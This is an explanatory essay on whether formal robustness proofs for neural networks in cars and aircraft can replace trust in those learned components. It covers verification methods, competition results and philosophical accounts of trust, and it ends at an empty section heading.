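# Whether verified robustness properties can replace trust in learned components of safety-critical systems

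## The question and the terms it uses

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish facts about trained neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour is learned from data. Its best-known result is the robustness proof, which shows that a network's output stays the same, or within set limits, for every input in a defined set. Researchers have applied verification to networks that steer cars and to networks that recommend turns to avoid mid-air collisions. Cars and aircraft can kill people, so it matters what a proof about one of their components justifies believing, and whether people still have to trust that component once the proof exists.

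### A steering network and a proof about fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small neural networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 using images from one front camera. The networks only steer; a conventional controller holds the car at 20 mph. At many points along a route, the researchers rendered two images from the same camera position, one in clear air and one in fog, and treated every blend of the two as a possible strength of fog. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, used the network's weights to compute how far fog of any of these strengths could push the steering from its clear-weather value, averaged over the route. The car has 2.19 feet of room on either side in its lane. The researchers counted a network as certified for fog if the worst case stayed below the steering error that would use up that room.

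Both networks passed on a simulated highway, including one trained without fog. The team trained two more on an arterial road with tighter corners, and neither passed. Ghalan and colleagues use "certified" to mean that a computed bound stayed under a threshold, and they warn that the word has no regulatory meaning here. They hold that such evidence can form part of a safety case (the argument that a system is acceptably safe) but cannot replace one.

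Suppose a manufacturer shows the highway result to an engineer, a regulator and a passenger. The engineer has the weights and the images and can rerun the calculation, so she can be very confident of the narrow claim that fog shifts the average steering only slightly at these camera positions and over this range of blends. The regulator has to decide about a vehicle on real roads, in fog that no simulator rendered, and needs further reasons to draw conclusions about crashes from the calculation. The passenger has neither the weights nor the training to read the proof, so her beliefs about the car depend on other people having done their work properly. It is not obvious that the same theorem gives all three equal justification for riding in the car.

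### Why learned components broke the older method

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the model inside such a component as a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters are determined during training. In a neural network the parameters are mostly weights, numbers that multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Training adjusted the steering networks' weights until each network's steering came close to that of a larger network, which had itself learned to imitate a conventional path-following controller. Nobody wrote a rule telling the steering networks to correct course when a lane marking drifts towards the middle of the image.

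The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. The distinction matters because a robustness proof covers one particular set of weights and no longer applies once the network is retrained.

Reviewers can check traditional software by reading it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, developers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, write code to meet those, and record the links in both directions. A reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, or start from a requirement and find its code and tests. Developers also measure how much of the code their requirement-based tests exercise. Code that no test reaches suggests a gap in the requirements or a function nobody asked for.

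Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain why neither check works for a trained network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and in practice no one can match a weight's value to a function the network performs. Code coverage can still be measured, but even full coverage shows almost nothing about what the network will do. The code that runs a network is a short sequence of arithmetic with hardly any branches, so almost any input executes all of it. They cite a case in which one randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage.

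The FAA attributes the problem to an implementation that is "learned, rather than designed." In its account, the designer cannot derive the detailed requirements, because the learned algorithm takes their place, and so cannot show that they together satisfy the higher-level ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that developers can still trace a requirement to training data and test cases. Such tracing shows that the network handles particular examples, but not that it meets the requirement in general.

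A robustness proof looks attractive here because it covers every input in some set, and engineers can obtain it without understanding the weights. But it does not restore the broken links. An engineer who has the fog proof still does not know which weights respond to lane markings, or whether the network uses lane markings at all.

### Hazards and specifications

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. For cars and aircraft, the relevant harms are death and injury.

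A *hazard* is a state of such a system from which an accident can follow. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, informally describes hazards as precursor states to accidents that the designer never wants the system to enter purposely. Eclipse documentation uses a definition from the handbook of STPA, a method of hazard analysis, which adds that the state leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Under both definitions, a hazard is a state of the whole system. A car going too fast for the fog is in a hazardous state even if every part works as intended. An engine that loses a little power has failed, but without putting anyone in much danger.

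*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through an aviation example for the FAA. In its hypothetical system, a network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft has strayed from the runway's centre line after touchdown, and a flight computer steers accordingly. The hazard analysis starts from the aircraft, where incorrect steering is catastrophic, and works down to the network. One cause is a lack of robustness, where slight noise or tilt in an image produces a wrong correction. Another is missing output, which occurs when an input filter correctly rejects an unfamiliar image. If that happens on all three cameras at once, the flight computer has no estimate to use for steering.

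A *specification* is the exact statement of what a component or system must do, and making it exact is hard. For example, Paul and colleagues list the requirement that, during approach and landing, the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's when it receives a filtered image. A pilot would understand this requirement, but a verifier could not check it, because it gives no tolerance for the angle and does not define the images it covers as sets of pixel values.

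A robustness property is a formal specification that a verifier can check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it this way: small changes to an input must cause only small changes to the output. The specification does not require the original output to be good. In the fog study, the verifier measures how far the network's steering in fog deviates from its own steering in clear air, so a network that steered badly in clear air, and equally badly in fog, would satisfy the property. Ghalan and colleagues address this by first testing each network's driving in clear conditions, but that test is not part of the proof.

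### Building it right and building the right thing

In engineering, *verification* checks whether a product meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification describes the product people need. NASA phrases the two questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" It counts test, analysis, inspection and demonstration as methods of verification. People who work on neural networks often use "verification" only for proof, which can make a network with a proved property sound more thoroughly checked than it is.

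The fog study illustrates the difference. The researchers first tried a standard formula for how fog scatters light. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but it changed the network's output far more than the simulator's fog did, so they dropped it. A proof about the formula's images could have been mathematically correct and still have been about the wrong fog. The researchers found the mismatch by comparing the network's responses to the two kinds of fog, which is validation. The rendered fog they used instead is also a stand-in for real fog, and all of their evidence comes from the simulator.

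People tend to underrate validation as a safety check. The textbook definition in O'Reilly's *Safety-critical systems* requires that such a system never harm people or its surroundings "irrespective of whether or not the system conforms to its specification". Under that definition, a manufacturer cannot excuse a crash by showing that the car met its specification.

Validation includes stating where the system will work. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for, such as roads, weather, airspace, speeds and time of day. (EASA uses this term for the learned component and "operational domain" for the whole system.) People describe such a domain largely in words and ranges, for example "highway, fog, 20 mph". A proof needs a *verified set*, a mathematically defined collection of inputs, and translating the description into such a set is difficult.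 Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example.

The written domain can also be wrong. EASA's glossary uses "novelty" for data that falls inside the domain only because its description omits a parameter. For example, a description that covers the density of fog but omits headlights reflecting off it would let in images that nobody planned for. The same glossary defines robustness as maintaining performance under *all foreseeable conditions*, which is far more demanding than a robustness property over a verified set, so a network can satisfy such a property and still not be robust by EASA's definition.

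### Testing and proof

A test runs a system on chosen inputs and records what happens. Even a long series of tests gives data only at separate points, so any belief about the inputs in between is an inference. A proof computes a limit that holds for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody will ever run. On the arterial road, the verified set spans 133 camera positions. Just ten strengths of fog at each position would make 10<sup>133</sup> combinations. The calculation covers all of them, and every strength in between, in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

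Lap tests and verification can disagree without either being wrong. One of the arterial networks kept its lane on every foggy lap, but the verifier did not certify it. Each lap used a single strength of fog, whereas the verifier allowed the strength to change from one camera position to the next. However, during a lap, the car's response to each steering command changes the next image. The proof leaves this out because the verifier works on images captured beforehand.

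Proof also has a practical limit. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that testing lacks formal guarantees, while formal verification has severe difficulty with large systems and with conditions that are hard to express mathematically. The researchers kept the steering networks small, at about 5,000 to 102,000 artificial neurons, so that the verifier could handle them. Vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with language to plan a drive, are far larger. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests them at chosen fog strengths, such as 0.3 and 0.7 on the study's scale.

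### Three claims about what a proof can replace

*Relying* on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. *Trusting* it, in the minimal sense needed for now, means relying on it beyond what one has checked. Regulators disagree about whether to speak of trust in AI. EASA lists trust by end users among its aims and has since proposed detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness". The FAA deliberately avoids mentioning trust in AI in its roadmap because it holds that treating software like a person blurs who is responsible for it.

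The *strong claim* is that a proof of robustness makes trust in the component unnecessary. Defending it requires showing that the verified set covers every input the component will meet, that the property rules out the hazards the component could cause, and that the proof applies to the system that actually runs. The highway results give the claim some support, since the verifier's result matched the simulated drives in every case. A single realistic way for an accident to happen while the proof still holds would count against it. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) suggests looking for one where the component's outputs start to alter its inputs, because local robustness relates inputs to outputs and does not address that feedback.

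The *moderate claim* is that a proof of robustness is one of several reasons that together justify relying on the component. Almost any relevant fact counts as a reason, so the claim is easy to accept and needs a demanding test. It gains support if a proof rules out failures that tests would probably miss, and if other evidence can cover what the proof leaves open. It loses support if the provable properties have little to do with how accidents happen, or if the other evidence would justify reliance just as well without the proof.

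The *transfer claim* is that a proof removes the need to trust the component in one respect and replaces it with a need to trust the trusted base and the people behind it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of the real system, including the specification, the verifier, the compiler, the hardware and the model of the sensors. One piece of evidence for the claim is Cordeiro and colleagues' observation that verifiers work on a translated copy of the network, in a file format whose operations have no formal definition, so someone has to vouch for the translation. Two findings would count against the claim. Engineers might manage to check the trusted base so thoroughly that they no longer needed to trust it in any meaningful sense, which would support something close to the strong claim. Or much of this trust might not have been transferred by the proof,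 because passengers already depended on the compiler and the hardware before anyone proved anything.

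## What a robustness proof states and how it is made

A robustness proof establishes a conditional statement about a network. Let f be the function that the network computes, X the verified set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The statement is:

for every x, if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∈ Y.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the condition on x the precondition and the condition on f(x) the postcondition. The statement doesn't restrict what the network does outside X. It is false if even one input in X has an unacceptable output, and such an input is called a counterexample. Verifiers therefore search for counterexamples and prove a property by showing that none exists.

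### Local, global and task-specific properties

*Local robustness* concerns the surroundings of one chosen input x₀, such as a single photograph:

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars stand for distance, ε is the largest input change that the property covers, and δ is the largest output change that it permits. For images, researchers often measure distance by the pixel value that changes most, so all pixels may change at once, each by up to ε, up or down. A classifier gives each possible class a score and picks the highest. Its postcondition is usually that the winning class stays the same, which means the margin between that class's score and every other score stays above zero.

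The radius ε is usually tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image benchmark in which each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 1. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, with radii such as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Science of Safe AI* criticises researchers for studying small, mathematically convenient changes to pixels when the changes that occur in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

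*Global robustness* covers every pair of nearby inputs in the whole input domain D:

for every x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ.

This implies local robustness at every point of D, including all the images that nobody has collected. A thousand local proofs do not add up to it. For a classifier that has to keep the same class, the global version asks for too much. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary somewhere between them, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be as close together as one likes. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates changes of class near the boundary. One way to write it is:

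for every x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the margin at x is at least κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

To prove this, a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once. VNN-LIB, the language in which competitors receive the properties they must verify, could not express such a statement until version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026.

*Task-specific properties* take X and Y from what the inputs and outputs mean. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft part has left, based on sensor readings. Some of their properties have this form:

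for every x, if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each reading i, then a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

Here an engineer decides in advance which estimates are sensible for which readings, as with the properties of the collision-avoidance networks. Such a property is neither stronger nor weaker than local robustness. It can cover a much larger region, and its limits on the output come from the task rather than from the network's own output at x₀. But it lets the estimate jump anywhere between a and b.

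### Probabilistic certificates

A statistical guarantee replaces "every x" with "most x". If inputs come from a probability distribution P, it has the form:

Pr[f(x) ∈ Y] ≥ 1 − p, for x drawn from P.

This is much weaker than a proof over the same inputs, because it allows some failures and does not identify the inputs that cause them. With p at one in ten thousand and a camera that delivers ten images a second, the guarantee allows a bad output every 17 minutes on average. It also no longer holds if the images start coming from a different distribution. Statistical methods do cope better with large networks and input sets, which is why the team behind NNV, one of the verifiers in the competition, added one.

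*Randomized smoothing* gives something in between. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its best-known guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They build a new classifier g from the network f by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + η) = c], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

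Suppose that at x₀ the winning class has probability at least p under this noise, and every other class at most q. Then g gives the same answer for every x closer to x₀ than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, R is about 0.58. That may look generous for pixel values between 0 and 1, but the change is a total over the whole image. Spread evenly over a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it allows each value to move by fewer than three steps out of 255.

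Like a local robustness proof, the guarantee covers every change within the radius. But engineers estimate p and q by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which they set beforehand. The certificate also applies only to g, so an engineer who installs f by itself, to save the time of running it repeatedly on noisy copies, has no guarantee. The advantage of smoothing is that it doesn't depend on f's internal structure, so it works for any network that is fast enough to run many times.

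### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a verifier produces a proof and how it can fail to. It has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each may move by 0.1 in either direction. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The decision margin is m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2, and the decision stays the same as long as m is positive. At the starting point, h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.2, so m = 0.3. The verifier has to show that m stays positive whenever x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3.

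The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.4, so h₂ does too. In the worst case h₁ is 0.1 and h₂ is 0.4, which gives

m ≥ 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1.

A negative lower bound does not show whether the network is robust. Here the worst case behind the bound cannot happen, because h₁ is 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ is 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.6. Interval propagation does not account for both hidden units depending on the same x₁.

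Linear propagation keeps track of that dependence. Neither x₁ − x₂ nor x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 goes below zero anywhere in the region, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged:

m = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7 − 2·x₂.

The x₁ terms cancel. The margin m is smallest when x₂ is at its maximum of 0.3, which gives m = 0.1. This is positive, so the property holds.

The network was equally safe under both calculations, and only the quality of the bound changed. Failing to prove a property therefore does not show that a network is unsafe. A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or return "unknown", which may only mean that the bound was too crude. An engineer who rejects a network because of an "unknown" result alone may be rejecting a safe one.

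### From bounds to complete answers

The example was easy because neither ReLU's input changed sign. If each network input can instead move by up to 0.14, z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ranges from −0.08 to 0.48. Then h₂ is zero in part of the region and equals z in the rest, so no single linear formula describes it.

The CROWN family of methods deals with this by enclosing each such ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

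α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The verifier works backwards from the margin, layer by layer, and replaces each ReLU with whichever line keeps the lower bound valid. This produces a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true margin, and its minimum over a box takes almost no time to compute. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to make the bound as high as possible. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

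In the example h₂ enters the margin with a minus sign, so the verifier needs the upper line, (6/7)·(z + 0.08). Substituting it gives

m ≥ 0.56 + x₁/7 − 13·x₂/7,

whose minimum, at x₁ = 0.36 and x₂ = 0.34, is −0.02. The answer is "unknown" again.

*Branch and bound* settles it by splitting the problem into two cases. Where z is at least zero, m = 0.7 − 2·x₂ as before, which is never below 0.02. Where z is below zero, h₂ is zero and m = x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, which is never below 0.22. The two cases cover the whole region and m is positive in both, so the verifier has proved the property. If the inputs may move by 0.16, splitting cannot prove the property, because x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.36 give m = −0.02, a real counterexample.

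Verifiers can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as here, or cut the input region into smaller boxes. β-CROWN uses the condition that defines each piece when it computes that piece's bounds. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) describes the resulting choice between incomplete and complete verifiers. An incomplete verifier stops splitting at some depth and returns "unknown", while a complete one continues until it has an answer, which can take exponentially many pieces.

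### Why exact verification is hard

A network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

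Checking is quick here because fixing the on-off state of every ReLU reduces the network to linear formulas, and linear programming can efficiently test whether any input fits them. Finding a counterexample is hard because a known hard problem, 3-SAT, can be translated into a network. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such unit per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so that output reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

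The inputs can still take values between 0 and 1, which don't represent true or false. A second output detects these values by adding up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables. This expression is zero when a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 is a solution to the original puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly find such an input or rule one out would solve 3-SAT quickly. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this type with up to 100 variables. Because the designer knows the right answer for each one, these networks also help catch faulty verifiers.

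NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the networks engineers want to verify may be much easier. Only experience with actual networks can show whether they are.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers give each verifier a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The properties include local robustness of image and malware classifiers, stability of controllers, limits on a power grid, and whether a filter recognises when someone asks a chatbot if it is human. Sasaki et al. (2026) point out that all the properties are "open-loop", meaning that they concern the network by itself and not the behaviour of a machine it controls.

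In both years, the networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 main-track instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The same verifier won in 2026 and solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, leaving 209 unsolved. The rise is weak evidence of progress because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

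| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers, short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
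| Whole main track | about 100–138 million | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The 94 per cent success rate overstates how close the problem is to being solved, because of the mix of instances. Almost a third of them come from the chatbot benchmark and its companion on medical questions, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. A network's size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are large but have only five inputs that can vary, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes. The classifiers with 100 classes have 3,072 inputs, and their designers had already removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove.

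Much of what verifiers achieve depends on branch and bound. One entrant, SuperSimple, omits it by design and uses only a search for counterexamples followed by bound propagation. On the collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 properties, while the leaders proved 139.

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by training it with the bounds in mind. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The best result for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was a certified accuracy of 66 per cent at a radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that the answer holds throughout the region. The same network's ordinary accuracy was 84 per cent. Across the six networks, 2,994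 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time. Kaulen turned 60 of these instances, chosen to include many hard ones, into a benchmark for the 2026 competition, and the winner solved 38.

The competition's two vision transformers, which use the same architecture as current language models, have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers shrank them so that verifiers might be able to handle them. For networks as large as those that now plan drives or answer questions, a proof over a useful set of inputs is infeasible, and the realistic options are smoothing or statistical guarantees.

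### What AI has changed

AI has made verifiers much easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner and over 400 more than the third-placed verifier, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Most of its methods are established, including bound propagation in the style of α-CROWN, but Wehbe and Bak think its branch-and-bound solver may be new.

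The results do not show that AI has extended the range of networks that anyone can verify. Vibecheck solved 33 of Kaulen's hard instances, compared with the winner's 38. There is also reason to doubt that the success of AI systems at writing mathematical proofs will carry over directly to this field. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) describe proving a network's properties in an interactive theorem prover, a program for building proofs step by step, as infeasible. Networks are massive, and their parts have no meaning of their own. Human and AI mathematicians rely on meaningful parts to replace a million cases with one lemma. Without such parts, a proof requires the enormous case analysis that verifiers already do. An AI system might still discover a better algorithm for that analysis, which would make verifiers faster.

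If AI writes more of the verifiers, checking their output becomes more important. The competition requires a counterexample when a verifier reports a violation, but it accepts a report of "proved" without a written proof. Its organisers name written proofs as a long-term goal. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a separate program that checks such proofs and a proof that this program is sound.

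### Constant and wrong

In the worked example, the margin over the original region is 0.7 − 2·x₂. The proof succeeded because x₁ cancelled out, which also means that x₁ does not affect the margin anywhere in that region. If the right decision changes when x₁ falls below 0.45, the network is wrong over a quarter of the region, even though the proof that its decision never changes is still correct.

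If the region around x₀ contains an input whose right answer differs from that at x₀, a network that is provably constant over the region must get at least one of the two inputs wrong. A larger region gives a stronger theorem, but past some size, any network that satisfies the theorem must make errors.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this kind of failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). Most research at the time looked for tiny changes to an image that wrongly alter the network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues instead changed the content of images so that a person would classify them differently but the network's output stayed the same.

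Florian Tramèr and colleagues then applied the idea to networks with proofs in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a radius of 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 is enough to turn some digits into others. The researchers made such changes within the certified radius and asked people what digit they saw. The network's answer matched theirs on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program and on 12 per cent of those the researchers altered by hand, which is about what guessing would achieve. The proofs were valid, but certified accuracy counts the original image's label as correct for the entire region, and that label was no longer correct for many of the altered images.

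Later work suggests that training can reduce the problem. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Roland Rauter and colleagues trained a network on both kinds of altered image together and got fairly good results on both. They also found that the earlier automatic method often mislabeled its altered images, so they had people label them. Relying on human labels makes the remedy hard to turn into a proof, because a verifier needs a formula for the right answer and people cannot label every image in a region.

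Large radii still reduce accuracy in Kaulen's 2026 networks. With the same architecture and the same set of photographs, raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 cut accuracy on unaltered photographs from 84 to 57 per cent. Excessive invariance may explain only part of the loss, since training a network to suit a verifier's bounds also restricts what it can learn.

Robustness properties also don't distinguish harmless changes of output from dangerous ones. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that might mistake a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign. An ordinary verifier would report the network as not robust, although the robot would only stop unnecessarily. Marzari and colleagues propose grouping the outputs so that a verifier can still prove that the output stays among the safety-critical signs, even if it cannot prove which one it is. The analyst has to draw up the groups, which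 they acknowledge is a matter of judgment.

A property that specified the right answer throughout the region would rule out the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found. Engineers can write such a property for estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life, where certain ranges of readings should produce certain ranges of estimates. They train networks to recognize pedestrians because no one can write down which combinations of pixels show one.

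## What trust is and what would justify it

An engineer who installs a pedestrian detector has to rely on it for images that no proof covers. She trusts it in the minimal sense of relying on it beyond what she has checked. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't trust it, because people can trust only other people. This disagreement matters for the strong claim because, if nobody can trust a network, a proof has no such trust to remove.

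### Trust between people

Philosophers usually explain trust by contrasting it with reliance, as Annette Baier did in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but not let down, let alone betrayed. Baier thinks the difference lies in good will. As a first approximation, she defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People often go on relying after they stop trusting. After somebody poisons the food in a shop, for example, customers may have to keep buying there and count on security guards to scare off the next poisoner. By the same reasoning, a passenger who expects a manufacturer to be careful only because it fears lawsuits is relying on the manufacturer without trusting it.

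Russell Hardin dropped good will from the definition in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). On his account, trusting someone means believing that it is in their interest to look after yours, typically because they want the relationship to continue. A passenger could trust a car manufacturer in this sense because she believes it hopes to sell her another car. Trust is then a belief about incentives, and evidence can support or undermine it like any other belief. But she needs to know a good deal about the manufacturer's incentives, and Hardin doubted that most citizens know enough about large institutions to trust them.

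Katherine Hawley thought that trusting a person to do something means taking them to have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. On her view, their motives don't matter. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. Someone who eats the leftovers every day relies on him, but he breaks no commitment if he finishes his lunch one day. Hawley's account fits engineering rather well, because manufacturers make commitments in writing.

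*Confidence* is only the expectation that things will go well. Someone on the riverbank can be confident that a bridge will hold without depending on it. *Trustworthiness* is a quality of the trusted party, and people can misjudge it. Onora O'Neill observes that deceivers attract trust and that trustworthy people often fail to get it. She therefore argues, in her lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002) and in later work, that institutions should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust, which requires evidence that people can use to tell who deserves it. A publicity campaign that made passengers equally comfortable in verified and unverified cars would increase trust but make it less well placed.

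### Can anyone trust a machine?

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone to do something involves confidence that they will do it, a belief that they are competent, and vulnerability to what they do. Real trust also leaves room for betrayal, which depends on the other party's motives.
2. If the motive has to be good will, the trusted party must be able to care that someone is counting on them. AI systems feel nothing, so they cannot care.
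3. If the motive has to be a commitment, the trusted party must understand what others expect and be a suitable target for blame. AI systems are not.
4. A third account, which Ryan calls "rational", ignores motives and treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour. AI systems can satisfy it, but it describes reliance.
5. So people can only rely on AI systems.

For a steering network with a hundred thousand artificial neurons, the second and third premises are hard to deny. The fourth is more doubtful. Ryan supports it with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. The case shows that trusting a person takes more than predicting their behaviour, but a different kind of trust might still apply to things.

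Ordinary speech suggests that people can trust machines. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics, points out that people take themselves to trust their own well-maintained car and to distrust a neighbour's wreck that has missed its safety tests for years. Anyone who thinks they are mistaken must explain why the mistake is so common. Ryan could answer that "trust" is often just a loose word for reliance, so usage alone doesn't settle much. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) describes a more substantial proposal by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They derive an AI system's obligations from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. On their account, a network that reliably swerved at every shadow would be predictable but not trustworthy, because swerving at shadows is not its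 function.

Ryan also raises a practical concern that calling AI trustworthy could shift responsibility away from the people who build and sell it. The FAA avoids the word for a similar reason. This concern is a good reason to be careful with language, but it doesn't show that trust in machines is impossible.

Another response is that trust in a machine is really trust in its makers. Ryan accepts trust of this kind, and Sanford Goldberg has argued that people whose devices fail them hold the designers to account. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, replies with the example of an old climbing rope. The manufacturer may have been excellent, but the climber needs to know whether this rope will still hold after years of use. Learned components raise a similar problem for a different reason, since even the most conscientious company may not know what its network does on images it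 hasn't tested. Another problem is that a company is a group, and according to Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If she was right, a passenger who "trusts the manufacturer" may still only be relying on it.

Nguyen thinks people can trust objects directly. To trust something to do a job, in his sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A beginner halfway up a cliff relies completely on the rope but keeps worrying about it. Some climbers come to trust the rope only by jumping off repeatedly until falling bores them. Earthquake survivors must still rely on the ground but can no longer take it for granted. Nguyen thinks people say that the ground or their own memory betrayed them because they had trusted it without question, almost as a part of themselves.

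He presents this as one form of trust among others, and it seems to describe better than Baier's definition how people live with cars. But the unquestioning attitude that frees a climber to concentrate on the climb is dangerous in a driver whose job is to supervise an automated steering system.

### Would checking remove trust?

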